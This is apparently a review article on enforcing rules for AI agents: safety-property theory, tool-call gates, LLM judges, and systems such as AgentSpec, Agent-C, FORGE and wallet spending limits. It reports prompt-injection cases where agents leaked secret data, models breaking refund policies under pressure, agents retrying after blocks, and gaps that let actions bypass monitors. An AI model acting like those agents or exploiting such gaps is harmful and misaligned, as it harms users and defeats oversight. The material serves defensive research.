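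A language model can suggest checks without any transaction history. In *FLAMES*, Eshghie, Morello and colleagues (2025) removed checks from real contracts and trained a model to fill the gaps. On 108 contracts with known exploits, its checks stopped 22 attacks without breaking the contract's tests, compared with 16 for the same model without this training. About a third of the checks from the version with the most training broke something the contract was supposed to do, and 20 of them could never pass and would have blocked every transaction.

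Bobadilla and colleagues ran all three tools on their benchmark. InvCon and InvCon+ found none of the 28 handwritten invariants, and FLAMES found two, for APEMAGA and Inverse Finance. The FLAMES paper, which shares an author with the benchmark, had already used APEMAGA as its example, so only Inverse Finance was a new success.

The result probably understates how many attacks the tools would stop, because the researchers counted a success only if a tool's output contained their own invariant. They therefore counted BEC as a miss for InvCon+, although a different rule might have blocked that attack. Trace2Inv, which they did not test, blocks many exploits with limits very different from handwritten invariants.

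FLAMES is also built on a small model from 2023. The AI auditors that found almost half of the serious bugs in Dedaub's old audits are far more capable, and the benchmark did not include any comparable model.

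## Which rules can a monitor enforce if it can only block actions?

A gate in front of an AI agent's email or payment tool usually can't undo an action after checking its result, as a smart contract can, so it has to allow or refuse the action beforehand. It can enforce "never pay anyone more than 500 a day", but not "every payment is eventually confirmed", because no single action breaks that rule. Computer scientists worked out this limit for ordinary programs decades ago, and recent work extends it to AI agents.

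### Bans and promises

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, distinguish two kinds of rule about what a program does over time. A safety property is a ban. If a run of the program breaks it, the violation happens at a definite step, and nothing the program does later can repair it. Write *σ* for a run, *σᵢ* for its first *i* steps and *P* for the set of runs that the rule permits. Then *P* is a safety property if, for every forbidden run *σ*, there is some *i* such that

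*σᵢβ* is not in *P*, for every possible continuation *β*.

"No email goes to an unapproved address" is a safety property, and so is the rule that three accounts sum to 100 at the end of every payment. If the total is 110 after one payment, the rule has been broken, even if a later correction brings the total back to 100.

A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as every request receiving an answer. A monitor can never report a violation, however long the run has lasted, because the program could still satisfy the property later. For example, a payment that has gone unconfirmed for 1,000 days could still be confirmed on day 1,001.

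Many practical rules combine a ban (a safety property) with a promise (a liveness property). A shop may want goods to leave only after payment, which is a ban, and every paid order to leave eventually, which is a promise. Alpern and Schneider proved that any rule that judges each run separately can be split into a safety property and a liveness property.

### Monitors that stop the program

In 2000, Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that watch a program's steps and terminate it when it is about to break a rule. He showed that they can enforce only safety properties. His argument rests on what such a monitor can't know or do:

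- It sees only one run, so the rule must be one that each run keeps or breaks by itself. This excludes a general ban on leaking secrets. Whether an output reveals a secret depends on what the output would have been if the secret had been different, and a single run doesn't contain that information.
- It can't see the future. If a run is unacceptable as it stands, the monitor must stop it, even if the program was about to put things right, because the program might also end there.
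- It has to reject a bad run after a finite number of steps, or it never rejects it at all.

A rule that meets all three conditions is a safety property, because it bans something that happens at a definite step and that nothing later can repair.

Schneider applies this to a seller who should serve customers after they pay. A monitor can stop a seller who has taken a payment from doing anything except providing the service. But the seller can still do nothing, because the monitor can't make them act.

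Even some safety properties can't be enforced by blocking actions. "Nobody waits more than 60 seconds for a file" is a safety property, because the violation happens when the 60 seconds run out. But the monitor can't enforce it, because time keeps passing after the program is stopped. If the rule allows 60 program steps instead of 60 seconds, the monitor can enforce it, because a stopped program takes no more steps. Adding a deadline to a promise therefore doesn't always make it enforceable. If a payment must be confirmed within 24 hours, a monitor can detect a missed deadline but can't prevent it by blocking actions.

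When the rule people want can't be enforced, they can sometimes enforce a stricter one. To prevent leaks, for example, a monitor could stop a program from sending any message after it has read a file. This also blocks harmless messages, and it works only if the monitor recognises every way of sending one.

### Holding actions back and releasing them later

In *Edit Automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) studied monitors that can suppress single actions and insert new ones, as well as stop a program. One of their examples is a cable car whose passengers must show a ticket, either before or after boarding. Suppose someone tries to board without having shown one. If a monitor that can only stop the run lets them board, they may never show a ticket, and if it stops them, it may be stopping someone who would have shown one after boarding. An edit automaton can instead show a ticket on the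 passenger's behalf, and it does no harm if the passenger shows one later as well.

A monitor can also hold actions back while telling the program that they have gone through. It keeps the actions on a list and carries them out only when the list as a whole obeys the rule. If a confirmation must follow every payment, the monitor holds each payment and carries out both actions only once the program issues the confirmation.

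Ligatti, Bauer and Walker's 2005 follow-up, *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, compares this to a database transaction. Uniswap v2 relies on the blockchain's all-or-nothing execution, which has a similar effect.

This method can enforce every safety property that a computer can check, except one that forbids even doing nothing. It can also enforce some rules that require something to happen eventually, provided that a permitted run keeps returning to points where everything so far is in order. Overlapping obligations can violate this condition. For example, a program might have to eventually close every file it opens, but always open the next file before closing the last one. It closes each file eventually, but at least one is always open, so a monitor that holds back the program's actions until all files are closed will never release any of them.

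Holding actions back also works only if the program can continue without their real results. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor can't pretend to send an email, wait for the reply and then decide whether to send it, because the reply comes only if the email has really been sent. They also proved, assuming the program could attempt any sequence of actions, that a monitor that must pass on each acceptable action before considering the next can again enforce only safety properties, even if it can edit. Monitors for AI agents are often in this position, because an agent usually needs the result of one tool call to choose the next.

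### A gate in front of irreversible actions

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, applies this theory to AI agents whose tool calls can't be undone. His gate must never let the agent break the rule and must never interfere with a run that obeys it. Ray proves that a gate can do both if and only if the rule is a safety property and the gate can compute, from the actions so far and the proposed one, whether the resulting history is still permitted.

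If both conditions hold, the gate is straightforward to build. It tracks the history and refuses exactly the actions that would make the history forbidden. A refused action has no effect on the outside world, so the history remains permitted and the agent can continue. Schneider's monitors instead end the run at the first attempted violation.

The rule that every payment is eventually confirmed shows why a gate can't enforce a promise. When the agent asks to pay, the gate has two options:

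- It can allow the payment. The agent may then never confirm it, and the gate can't take the money back.
- It can block the payment. But the agent may have been about to confirm it, in which case the gate has interfered with a run that obeyed the rule.

Ray's general proof repeats this reasoning at every step. If a rule is not a safety property, it forbids some endless run that, at every point, could still continue in a way the rule permits. The gate has to allow each step, so it allows the whole run. Randomizing the gate's decisions or letting it replace one action with another doesn't remove this limit.

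In practice, people can often work around the theorem's limit by turning a promise into a condition that must hold before the action. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* uses the rule that an irreversible action on an object requires prior approval for that object. A gate can enforce this rule, but it also blocks payments that someone would have approved afterwards.

A monitor that can only block actions can't make an agent do its job. An agent that should pay the rent can fail by not paying. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, tested a gate that tracked which steps of a project an agent had completed. The gate could refuse repeated, cancelled or premature steps, but it couldn't prevent the agent from leaving out a step that was due, because there was no action to refuse.

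### A spending cap with numbers

One of Ray's examples is a daily cap on payments to each recipient. Let *c* be the cap, *s* the amount the agent has already paid this recipient today, and *v* the proposed payment. The gate blocks the payment if

*s* + *v* > *c*,

and otherwise allows it and adds *v* to *s*. Suppose the cap is 500 and the agent has already paid a supplier 450:

| Proposed payment | Paid so far | Paid so far plus proposed | Decision | Paid afterwards |
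|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 450 | 490 | Allow | 490 |
| 20 | 490 | 510 | Block | 490 |
| 10 | 490 | 500 | Allow | 500 |

The blocked payment doesn't count towards the total, so the payment of 10 still goes through. Splitting a large payment into small ones doesn't get around the cap, because the gate adds them up.

However, a cap per recipient doesn't limit total spending. An agent that pays 500 to each of 30 recipients spends 15,000 in a day without breaking the rule. To prevent this, the gate needs a separate cap and counter for all payments together. The agent can also pay the same supplier 500 just before midnight and 500 just after. The date has to come from a clock the agent can't influence, or the agent could start a new day whenever it reached the cap.

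Rules with counters can be hard to check for mistakes. For example, before switching on a set of rules, its author might want to know whether it can ever block anything. Ray shows that no program can always answer this question if the rules can use two counters that go up and down and can test whether a counter is zero. Two such counters can imitate any computer program, so the question becomes whether an arbitrary program ever finishes, which is undecidable. Spending caps avoid the problem because their counters only rise and the gate compares them only with fixed numbers. Once the count has passed the cap, its exact value no longer matters, which leaves a finite number of cases to check.

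### When the rule depends on a judgement

A payment gate can enforce a spending limit of 500 by arithmetic, blocking a payment of 20 when 490 has already been spent. A rule against emailing private data requires a person, or more often another AI model, to judge whether an email contains any, and those judgments will sometimes be wrong. The monitor's designers then have to balance missed violations against false blocks.

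Suppose a judge gives each email a high, medium or low risk score. In a test with 100 emails that contain private data and 100 that don't, the scores are:

| Score | With private data | Without private data |
|---|---|---|
| High | 70 | 5 |
| Medium | 25 | 25 |
| Low | 5 | 70 |

If the gate blocks only emails with high scores, it misses 30 violations and blocks 5 harmless emails. If it also blocks emails with medium scores, it misses 5 violations and blocks 30 harmless emails. To catch the last 5 violations, it would have to block every email, including all 100 harmless ones.

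Suppose a developer adds a wrapper (extra software around the judge) that sees only these scores. The wrapper can change how often the gate blocks each group, for example by blocking half of the medium scores at random, which gives 17.5 misses and 17.5 false blocks on average. But it can't separate the harmful emails within a group from the harmless ones. Its best strategy is to block groups in order, starting with the one that has the most violations per harmless email. Neyman and Pearson proved in 1933 that this kind of test is optimal, and Ray applies their result to gates. For any given rate of misses, no wrapper can reduce the rate of false blocks below a minimum set by the information it uses.

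Better information can improve the trade-off. Ray showed a judge two versions of each of 123 tool calls. The action and text were identical, but the instruction came either from the user, who was authorised to give it, or from a tool's output, which was not. A judge that reads only the action can't tell the two versions apart. When the source was included, a 7-billion-parameter judge gave the unauthorised version a higher risk score in 116 pairs. A 3-billion-parameter judge did so in only 15 and scored the rest equally, so the judge also has to be capable enough to use the information.

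A gate that misses few violations can also block many ordinary tasks. Ray tested judges on 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attackers' goals, and set each judge's threshold with the aim of missing at most 10 per cent of violations. With Google's Gemma 2 9B as the judge, the gate missed 1 per cent of violations but falsely blocked 78 per cent of the ordinary tasks. When the target was 5 per cent, the method blocked everything for all 23 judges, because there were too few examples of violations to justify any other threshold.

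These figures are probably worse than a well-designed gate would achieve. The judges saw only about a line of instructions with no context, and some attackers' goals look harmless unless the judge is told who asked. On a smaller set of 60 tool calls, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model missed about 6 per cent of violations and blocked 3 per cent of legitimate actions at the same 10 per cent target.

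Even a low miss rate adds up if an agent keeps trying. If a gate misses 1 per cent of violations, independently each time, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts gets through is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18 per cent.

Anyone who can insert text into the judge's input may be able to make a violation look harmless. A spending cap that uses only the amount, recipient and date doesn't have this weakness.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar difference between rules that software can check and rules that need judgement. On simulated customer service tasks for an airline, their gate raised a large model's success rate from 39 to 54 per cent. On another benchmark, the agent had to recognise from ordinary text when an action was due. The gate's judgement was often wrong there, so enforcing it made a smaller model do worse than it did without help.

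### Blocking changes what the agent does next

An agent may respond to a blocked action by giving up, asking for permission or looking for another way to do the same thing. Developers can therefore predict a gate's performance by counting the violations and legitimate actions it would have blocked in runs recorded without it only if blocking an action doesn't change what the agent does afterwards.

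Ray illustrates the problem with two systems that look identical until a gate blocks an action. Suppose that in both, half of the agent's first actions are violations, and whenever the first action goes through, the next one is harmless. The judge gives every action the same score, so a gate that must let no violation through has to block every first action. After a block, one agent always proposes something harmless, which the gate can allow. The other proposes a new violation half of the time, so the gate has to block its second action too. On average, the gate blocks 0.5 legitimate actions per run for the first agent and 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for the second.

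Recordings made without a gate contain no blocks, so they are the same for both agents, and so is the judge's accuracy. The developer therefore can't use this data to predict which of the two losses to expect.

Ray also looked for this effect by running an agent on 389 combinations of a task and a planted attack, with and without a gate. With a strict gate, 34 attacks succeeded only when the gate was off, and 5 succeeded only when it was on. With a more lenient gate, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate as proof that blocking redirected the agent. Some of them may be due to chance, however, since the number of successful attacks without a gate fell from 45 to 38 when he repeated the test.

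Replays of old Ethereum transactions have the same limitation, because they don't show what a blocked customer or thief would have done next. With AI agents, developers can at least rerun the agent with the gate on, and Ray recommends that anyone reporting results for a gate run the same tasks with and without it.

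## How do systems that enforce rules on AI agents work?

A developer can put a rule for an AI agent in the prompt, the text that the language model reads before it acts, or in separate software that checks each tool call. The model usually follows a rule in the prompt, but it may misinterpret the rule, or a later message may override it. Separate software can block a forbidden call regardless of the model's output, as long as every action passes through that software. Security engineers call this condition complete mediation.

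The research systems AgentSpec, Agent-C and PCAS enforce rules in this way. They differ mainly in whether a rule can depend on the next action, the order of earlier calls, or the information that influenced an action.

### Why a prompt is not enough

Microsoft, which has published a rule system for agents, explains that a model reads the developer's instructions in the same stream of text as users' messages, retrieved documents and tool results. An attacker may have put instructions into some of that text, which is known as prompt injection.

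Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, tested an agent that could read secret files and send emails. The prompt told the agent not to leak data. The researchers then had it summarise an external document in which they had planted a demand for secret files, presented as a mandatory compliance audit. In all five trials, the agent emailed top-secret merger plans to the attacker.

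That agent ran on GPT-4.1-mini, a small and fairly old model, but larger models also break rules in their prompts. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the policy of an online shop, which allows refunds only to the original payment method or to a gift card. When a customer who had paid by credit card insisted on a refund to PayPal, the model tried to make it. The model followed the policy 93 per cent of the time across 115 ordinary shop tasks, but only 24 per cent of the time in 17 tasks with a malicious customer. In 29 per cent of the malicious cases, the customer got what the policy forbade.

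Prompts help reduce violations, but they can't rule them out. In another of Palumbo and colleagues' tests, repeating the user's request after each batch of tool results cut the attack success rate from 25.2 to 14.1 per cent.

### AgentSpec: checking the next action

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, describe a small language for rules about agents. Wang and colleagues presented it at ICSE, a software engineering conference, in April 2026. Each rule has a trigger, one or more conditions called predicates, and an enforcement action. One of their examples covers bank transfers:

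- **Trigger:** the agent is about to transfer money.
- **Predicate:** the recipient is not a verified family member.
- **Enforcement:** the user must confirm the transfer.

Suppose a user tells the agent to send 100 dollars to Bob, meaning their son. The call takes this path:

1. The model proposes a transfer to a particular Bob. LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents, would normally run it straight away.
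2. AgentSpec intercepts the call and looks for rules with a matching trigger.
3. It evaluates the predicates, which are short Python functions that return true or false.
4. If all of a rule's predicates are true, AgentSpec carries out the enforcement action. Otherwise the transfer goes ahead.

The system asks the user a question before acting if the model has picked a new colleague who is also called Bob, but doesn't interrupt if it has picked the son.

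A rule can also stop the agent, run a preset action, or tell the model to reconsider. The last option is much weaker than the others because it leaves the decision with the model. Events other than a proposed action can trigger a rule too, such as a self-driving car detecting a pedestrian.

Wang and colleagues tested handwritten rules in three settings. In the first, they gave a programming agent 750 risky instructions, such as one to plant a destructive command in a system file. The agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of those programs, or 79 per cent. The paper reports a rate of over 90 per cent, which matches its data only if one leaves out two categories in which the code did not contain the flaw the agent had been told to write. The researchers judged 58 of the 333 flagged programs harmless and let them run, so about one flag in six was a false alarm.

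In the second setting, a household robot was told to do things such as pour water onto a laptop. One rule stops the robot from pouring unless the target is on a list of things that may get wet, such as houseplants. This rule alone prevented 96 dangerous scenarios. Without rules, the robot completed up to 79 per cent of the dangerous tasks, depending on the type of hazard. With rules, it completed none, and the share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent. In the third setting, a self-driving car with rules obeyed traffic law in all eight scenarios in which it had previously broken the law or got stuck.

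Checking the predicates took under 3 milliseconds on average, while a whole run took 10 to 25 seconds. The main cost of such a system is writing the rules, so Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 model write them:

| Setting | Result of o1's rules | One of the mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | Identified 87.26 per cent of risky code | Protected only the sensitive files named in the examples |
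| Household robot | 95.56 per cent precision, 70.96 per cent recall | Banned all pouring, including watering plants |
| Driving | Prevented law-breaking in 5 of 8 scenarios | Limited the speed in fog or rain only in the fast lane |

Precision is the share of stopped actions that were dangerous, and recall is the share of dangerous actions that the rules stopped. The paper may have swapped the two, because it says that the rules stopped 95.56 per cent of the risky cases, which would be recall, and that it used the safe tasks to calculate recall, although safe tasks affect only precision. If the figures are swapped, o1's rules missed fewer than 5 per cent of the dangerous actions, but about 29 per cent of the actions they stopped were safe.

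### Agent-C: checking the order of calls

A shop assistant that opens a customer's order may be doing its job or leaking private data, depending on whether it has checked who the customer is. Kamath and colleagues built Agent-C for rules of this kind. Its language has words such as "before" and "after", and one of its rules says, in effect:

*Before opening an order, the agent must have looked up the customer by email. The lookup must have succeeded, and the order must belong to the customer it found.*

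Suppose that Sofia owns order 1 and somebody else owns order 2. Agent-C then decides as follows:

| Proposed call | Earlier successful lookup | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Open order 1 | None | Block |
| Look up Sofia's email address | None | Allow |
| Open order 1 | Sofia | Allow |
| Open order 2 | Sofia | Block |

The trace shows that the agent has looked up Sofia, but it doesn't show who owns order 2. Agent-C looks up the owner in the shop's database, using read-only functions that the tools' developers supply. It enforces the refund rule in the same way, by looking up how the customer originally paid.

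To reach a decision, Agent-C translates the trace, the proposed call and the rule into a logical formula and passes it to a solver, the type of program that Certora's prover relies on. Write *τ* for the trace so far and *a* for the proposed call. Agent-C allows *a* if

*τ*, followed by *a*, can still be continued in some way that obeys the rule.

Agent-C therefore blocks a call only when the violation would be beyond repair, as in Alpern and Schneider's definition of a safety property.

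When Agent-C blocks a call, the model has to produce another. If the developers run the model themselves, Agent-C can go back to where the faulty call began and have the model rewrite only that part, with the same mistake made less likely. Companies that sell access to their models don't reveal the probabilities this requires, so Agent-C has to request a whole new answer from those models. After a set number of failed attempts, the model receives an error message instead of another chance.

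The language can also express obligations, such as "after opening a file, the agent must close it". Like any gate that can only block actions, Agent-C can't force the agent to close the file, so it checks for unmet obligations when the agent tries to end the session. If the file is still open, the session ends with an error, which alerts the developers to the problem but doesn't close the file.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on simulated customer service for the shop and for an airline. A task counted as completed only if the agent also obeyed the rules:

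| Model and setting | Obeyed the rules, without → with Agent-C | Completed the task, without → with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, shop | 38 → 100 per cent | 26 → 53 per cent |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93 → 100 per cent | 77 → 80 per cent |
| GPT-5, shop | 92 → 100 per cent | 71 → 74 per cent |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35 → 100 per cent | 17 → 36 per cent |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70 → 100 per cent | 42 → 44 per cent |
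| GPT-5, airline | 71 → 100 per cent | 38 → 43 per cent |

No malicious customer succeeded against Agent-C. Its perfect scores for obedience were expected because it runs only calls that satisfy its rules. Agents also completed more tasks with Agent-C than without it, so they often found a permitted way to continue after a block. The improvement was large for the weaker model and small for the stronger ones. With Qwen3-32B, Agent-C made ordinary tasks take 44 per cent longer on average.

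Kamath and colleagues also wrote the shop's and airline's rules in AgentSpec's language and tested them with Qwen3-32B. AgentSpec raised obedience to 84 per cent in the shop and 79 per cent at the airline. Its completion rate was well below Agent-C's in the shop but slightly higher at the airline (39 per cent against 36). The comparison comes from the developers of a competing system, who may not have achieved AgentSpec's best performance.

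Some of the policies require the customer's explicit consent, so the researchers gave the agent an extra tool that records consent in the trace. The agent calls this tool itself, and the paper doesn't describe any check that the customer really agreed. A model that misunderstood the customer could record consent the customer never gave, and Agent-C would accept it, which is the risk Ferrando warns about.

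Writing rules in formal logic takes expertise, but AI can also help with this. Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated the shop's written policy into Agent-C's language, and a small Qwen model performed exactly as well under the translated rules as under the handwritten ones. This is a better result than o1's for AgentSpec, but it comes from a single policy that was already precise.

### PCAS: tracking what influenced an action

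Palumbo and colleagues introduced PCAS, the Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems, in February 2026 and renamed it FORGE in the revised paper of October 2026. It is meant to enforce rules about where information comes from and where it goes. Their main example is a rule that forbids an agent from sending a message to an outsider if the message carries sensitive data and untrusted text has influenced it.

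FORGE's rules are in Datalog, a language made up of facts and if-then statements. The example becomes

`Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).`

The symbol ":-" means "if" and the commas mean "and", so FORGE denies action *a* if it sends something outside, is tainted and contains a secret. Two further rules define "tainted":

- An event is tainted if it brings in text from an untrusted source.
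- An event is tainted if it depends on a tainted event.

Because the definition refers to itself, FORGE can track influence through any number of steps. If an agent reads a supplier's document, summarizes it and uses the summary in an email, the email is tainted as well.

To apply these rules, FORGE keeps a graph of events. Each message, tool call and result is a point in the graph, with arrows leading to it from everything that may have influenced it. When the agent tries to send an email, the following happens:

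1. FORGE holds the email back and waits until the graph includes every event that led to it.
2. It collects the facts that the rules need, such as whether the recipient is an outsider and which earlier events fed into the email. It also checks the credentials of the user for whom the agent is acting, instead of relying on what the agent says.
3. A Datalog program works out what follows from the facts. If any rule denies the email, FORGE blocks it, even if another rule allows it. If no rule applies, a default setting decides.
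4. After a block, FORGE gives the agent the reason, so that it can try something else.

FORGE treats everything a model writes as dependent on everything the model was given, because nobody can reliably tell which parts of its input a model has used. For a single agent that keeps its whole conversation, one untrusted document taints all later messages, and the graph provides little more information than a list of past events would. The graph is more useful when several agents work side by side, because what one agent reads doesn't taint another agent's work unless a message connects them.

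*Before the Tool Call* (2026), a paper on a competing system, reports that PCAS originally raised policy compliance from 48 to 93 per cent, with no violations in the runs it monitored. Since there were no violations, the compliance figure must also measure something else, or it would be 100 per cent. The October version reports new experiments. In the test with the merger plans, three different sets of FORGE rules each stopped the leak in all five trials and still let the agent email a harmless report to a colleague.

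One test used a system of several agents that looks for links between drugs and health problems. The agents were supposed to get approval before using a database of drug labels. They made 40 unauthorised requests over 15 runs without FORGE and none with it, and the answers were just as accurate with FORGE.

On a newer version of the customer service tasks, FORGE raised the average success rate from 74.7 to 81.5 per cent for the airline and from 86.3 to 87.4 per cent for the shop. Most of the airline gain came from GPT-5.2, whose success rate rose from 63.0 to 77.5 per cent, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell slightly. The improvement was concentrated in tasks where FORGE had blocked at least one action. The airline success rate on those tasks rose by 31 percentage points, presumably because the agents used the reason given for the block to correct their mistakes.

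AgentDojo, a set of office, banking and travel tasks with planted attacks, shows the costs more clearly. All four versions below used GPT-4o and repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results:

| Additional defence | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1 per cent | 83.7 per cent |
| A model selects the permitted tools from the user's request | 3.1 per cent | 73.4 per cent |
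| FORGE blocks consequential actions once the agent has read untrusted text | 0.6 per cent | 33.2 per cent |
| FORGE checks whether the user requested each action and where its target came from | 0.9 per cent | 62.5 per cent |

A strict rule about untrusted text makes an agent nearly useless for tasks that involve reading other people's messages. The finer rule about each action lets the agent complete almost twice as many tasks with practically the same protection, but the agent still fails a quarter of the tasks it would complete without the rule. Restricting the agent's tools loses about half as many tasks and stops most attacks. FORGE's extra protection is therefore worthwhile mainly where a single successful attack would do serious harm.

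### One email, three decisions

Suppose a company has two agents. One has read a secret salary file. The other has written a market report from public sources and now wants to email it to a customer. The company wants to keep the salaries from leaking, and could write a different rule in each system:

| System | What the rule considers | Rule | Decision on the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | The proposed action | Ask the user before emailing an outsider | Ask |
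| Agent-C, with one trace for both agents | Earlier calls | Never email an outsider after reading a secret file | Block |
| FORGE | The events that led to the action | Never email an outsider if a secret file influenced the email | Allow |

AgentSpec's rule triggers a question about every such email, and people who get many needless questions may stop reading them. Agent-C's rule blocks the report even though it contains nothing secret. Giving each agent its own trace would fix that, but would also let the second agent email salaries it had received from the first. FORGE can distinguish these cases if it has recorded every message between the agents.

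The differences are less sharp in practice than in the table. AgentSpec's Python functions also receive the agent's past actions, so a programmer could write a check on the history by hand. Many useful rules need no history. For example, a ban on deleting a customer database written in AgentSpec is as effective as one written in FORGE, and much easier to write and test.

### Use outside research

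Companies have started to build similar checks into their products. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, an open format for such rules, defines eight points at which software can check an agent, including just before and just after each tool call. At each point a rule can allow the action, allow it with a warning, deny it or refer it to someone else. If the check itself fails, the specification is designed to block the action. The rule in Microsoft's example forbids an agent to email outsiders, and the same rule file works for agents written in different programming languages. A rule can use only the information that the developer's software passes to it, so a rule about earlier calls works only if that software keeps a record of them. Microsoft says the next version of its toolkit for governing agents will use the specification.

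Other developers offer ready-made filters, often called firewalls. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes one that works with 14 agent toolkits. It searches the text of each tool call for signs of known attacks, then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. In testing, it stopped all 48 attacks and wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls. Those six were all database queries that contained the word "or". The attacks used known techniques, and the researchers acknowledge that their filter may miss new ones.

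### What every gate takes for granted

All of these systems rely on complete mediation, which means that every action the rules cover must pass through the monitor. FORGE covers the tool calls of several agent toolkits and two common Python libraries for web requests, but an agent's code can also open a network connection without using any of them. Palumbo and colleagues say that FORGE guarantees nothing about such connections. Aegis has the same limitation for calls made outside the software it monitors. In the AgentDojo tests, the few attacks that still had an effect under FORGE worked through the agent's final written answer, which FORGE did not check in that setup.

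Rules are particularly hard to enforce on a tool that runs programs. AgentSpec treats running a program as one action, even if the program deletes files, visits websites and sends data. Its rules search the program's text for warning signs, such as a web address that is not on an approved list, but the search may miss an address that the program assembles while running. Wang and colleagues call their check an initial safeguard and suggest tracing how data move through the program. A developer could also use the operating system to restrict the program's network access, which does not require understanding the code.

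The gate also needs accurate information. Even a correct rule can fail if a tool's description is false. Agent-C also relies on nothing else changing the shop's data while it makes a decision. If an employee cancels an order just after Agent-C looks it up, the agent may act on outdated information. FORGE's rule about secrets works only if someone has correctly marked which files are secret and which sources are untrusted.

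Finally, the rule has to be right. Palumbo and colleagues note that enforcement can't recover a condition the rule's author left out. When an AI model translates a written policy into Datalog, they recommend checking that every requirement in the policy has at least one rule and that every rule has a basis in the policy. Software can also search the finished rules for contradictions and duplicates. These checks would probably have caught o1's speed limit for the fast lane, because the traffic law it came from applies to every lane. They can't catch a requirement that is missing from the written policy.

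## Which quantities can an AI agent be required to conserve?

Money is almost the only quantity an agent can be required to conserve in the strict sense. If an agent pays 40 units, its balance must fall by 40 and the recipient's must rise by 40, as in the three-account ledger. Most published rules for agents are weaker. They cap what an agent may spend or do, or stop it from passing on more authority than it has.

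| Kind of rule | Condition | Example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservation | Total after = total before + declared change | Payments between accounts leave the total at 100 | Money that goes to the wrong account |
| Upper limit | Total ≤ cap | An agent spends at most 500 a day | 400 spent on useless goods |
| One-way rule | Amount after ≤ amount before | A helper agent gets no permission that its parent lacks | Misuse of a permission that the parent does have |

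Ten missing units violate a conservation rule just as ten extra units do. A cap detects only excess, so an agent that buys nothing still satisfies it. Someone also has to choose the cap, and setting one for an agent is as hard as setting one for a DeFi vault. The correct total in a ledger requires no such choice because it follows from the entries.

### Limits in the wallet

The agent Lobstar Wilde meant to tip someone $100 in cryptocurrency but sent tokens worth $450,000. An attacker tricked another agent, AIxbt, into sending $100,000 worth of ether. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) uses both cases to argue that such access creates new kinds of harm, partly because nobody can reverse the payments.

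In *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, a survey of 317 works, Algithami (2026) explains that anyone who holds a wallet's private key, the secret that signs its transactions, controls its money. The owner can't narrow or withdraw that power as they could with a password for a web service. Newer Ethereum accounts separate permission to pay from ownership of the key, so a wallet can apply its own rules.

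Wang (2026), in *AESP*, describes a protocol of this kind, which exists as open-source software. The agent can request a payment, but a separate program holds the key and signs only after eight checks:

1. The amount is within the limit for one payment.
2. The time falls within permitted hours.
3. The recipient is on an approved list.
4. The blockchain is on an approved list.
5. The type of operation is on an approved list.
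6. The agent has already made a successful payment under this policy, if the owner wants to review the first one.
7. Enough money will remain afterwards.
8. The payment fits the budgets for the day, the week and the month.

If a check fails, the program asks the owner, who has 30 minutes to answer by default. Wang's planned test policy allows 100 units per payment and 500 per day. Under such a policy, Lobstar Wilde's tip would have needed the owner's approval. So would the payment to AIxbt's attacker, because the attacker's address would almost certainly not have been on the approved list.

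The program checks the budget and reserves the amount in a single step, so two simultaneous requests can't both use the last 100 units. It also keeps counting a payment it has signed, even if the payment never appears on the blockchain, because the agent could still send it later. Until old payments drop out of the 24-hour window, a real conservation rule therefore holds inside the cap:

daily allowance = spent + reserved + still available.

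Each payment moves units from "available" to "reserved" and then to "spent". The spending limit is the further condition that the available amount never falls below zero.

The protocol has several gaps. Limits apply to each token separately, so an agent allowed 500 a day in each of two dollar-pegged tokens can spend 1,000 a day in total. If an agent has several policies, a payment needs to satisfy only one of them, so the most permissive one applies. The owner can freeze an agent at any time, but this doesn't recall payments the program has already signed. An attacker who controls the agent can spend the whole daily budget within seconds of the start of permitted hours. If the agent can reach the signing functions directly, it can bypass all the checks.

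Wang reports 208 software tests but no results against attacks. The planned trial aims to block at least 90 per cent of 1,000 unauthorised requests while stopping or questioning at most 5 per cent of 500 legitimate ones. Meeting these targets would prove little, because about 950 of the unauthorised requests are designed to break at least one of the eight conditions, and the legitimate ones meet them all. The other 50 or so are more interesting because they pass every check individually but do harm together, for example by using up the day's allowance in minutes.

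*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) is a survey chapter that describes an architecture without building it. Gong recommends enforcing spending caps, approved recipients, time limits and the power to revoke permission as close to the wallet as possible, where they still work if the software directing the agent misbehaves. The wallet can check whether a supplier is approved, but Gong leaves judging whether it is a good choice to systems outside the wallet and, in doubtful cases, to people. A spending limit can't reveal that a malicious web page has manipulated the agent, or that the data the agent bought were worthless.

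### One budget, several agents

*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) gives an example in which two agents share a budget of 100,000 dollars. Agent A may spend 45,000 or nothing, and agent B may spend 60,000 or nothing. Either purchase alone fits the budget, but together they cost 105,000.

| Request | If each agent decides for itself | If one program decides for both |
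|---|---|---|
| A wants to spend 45,000 | A pays | The program approves, leaving 55,000 |
| B wants to spend 60,000 at the same moment | B pays, and the budget is 5,000 short | The program refuses |

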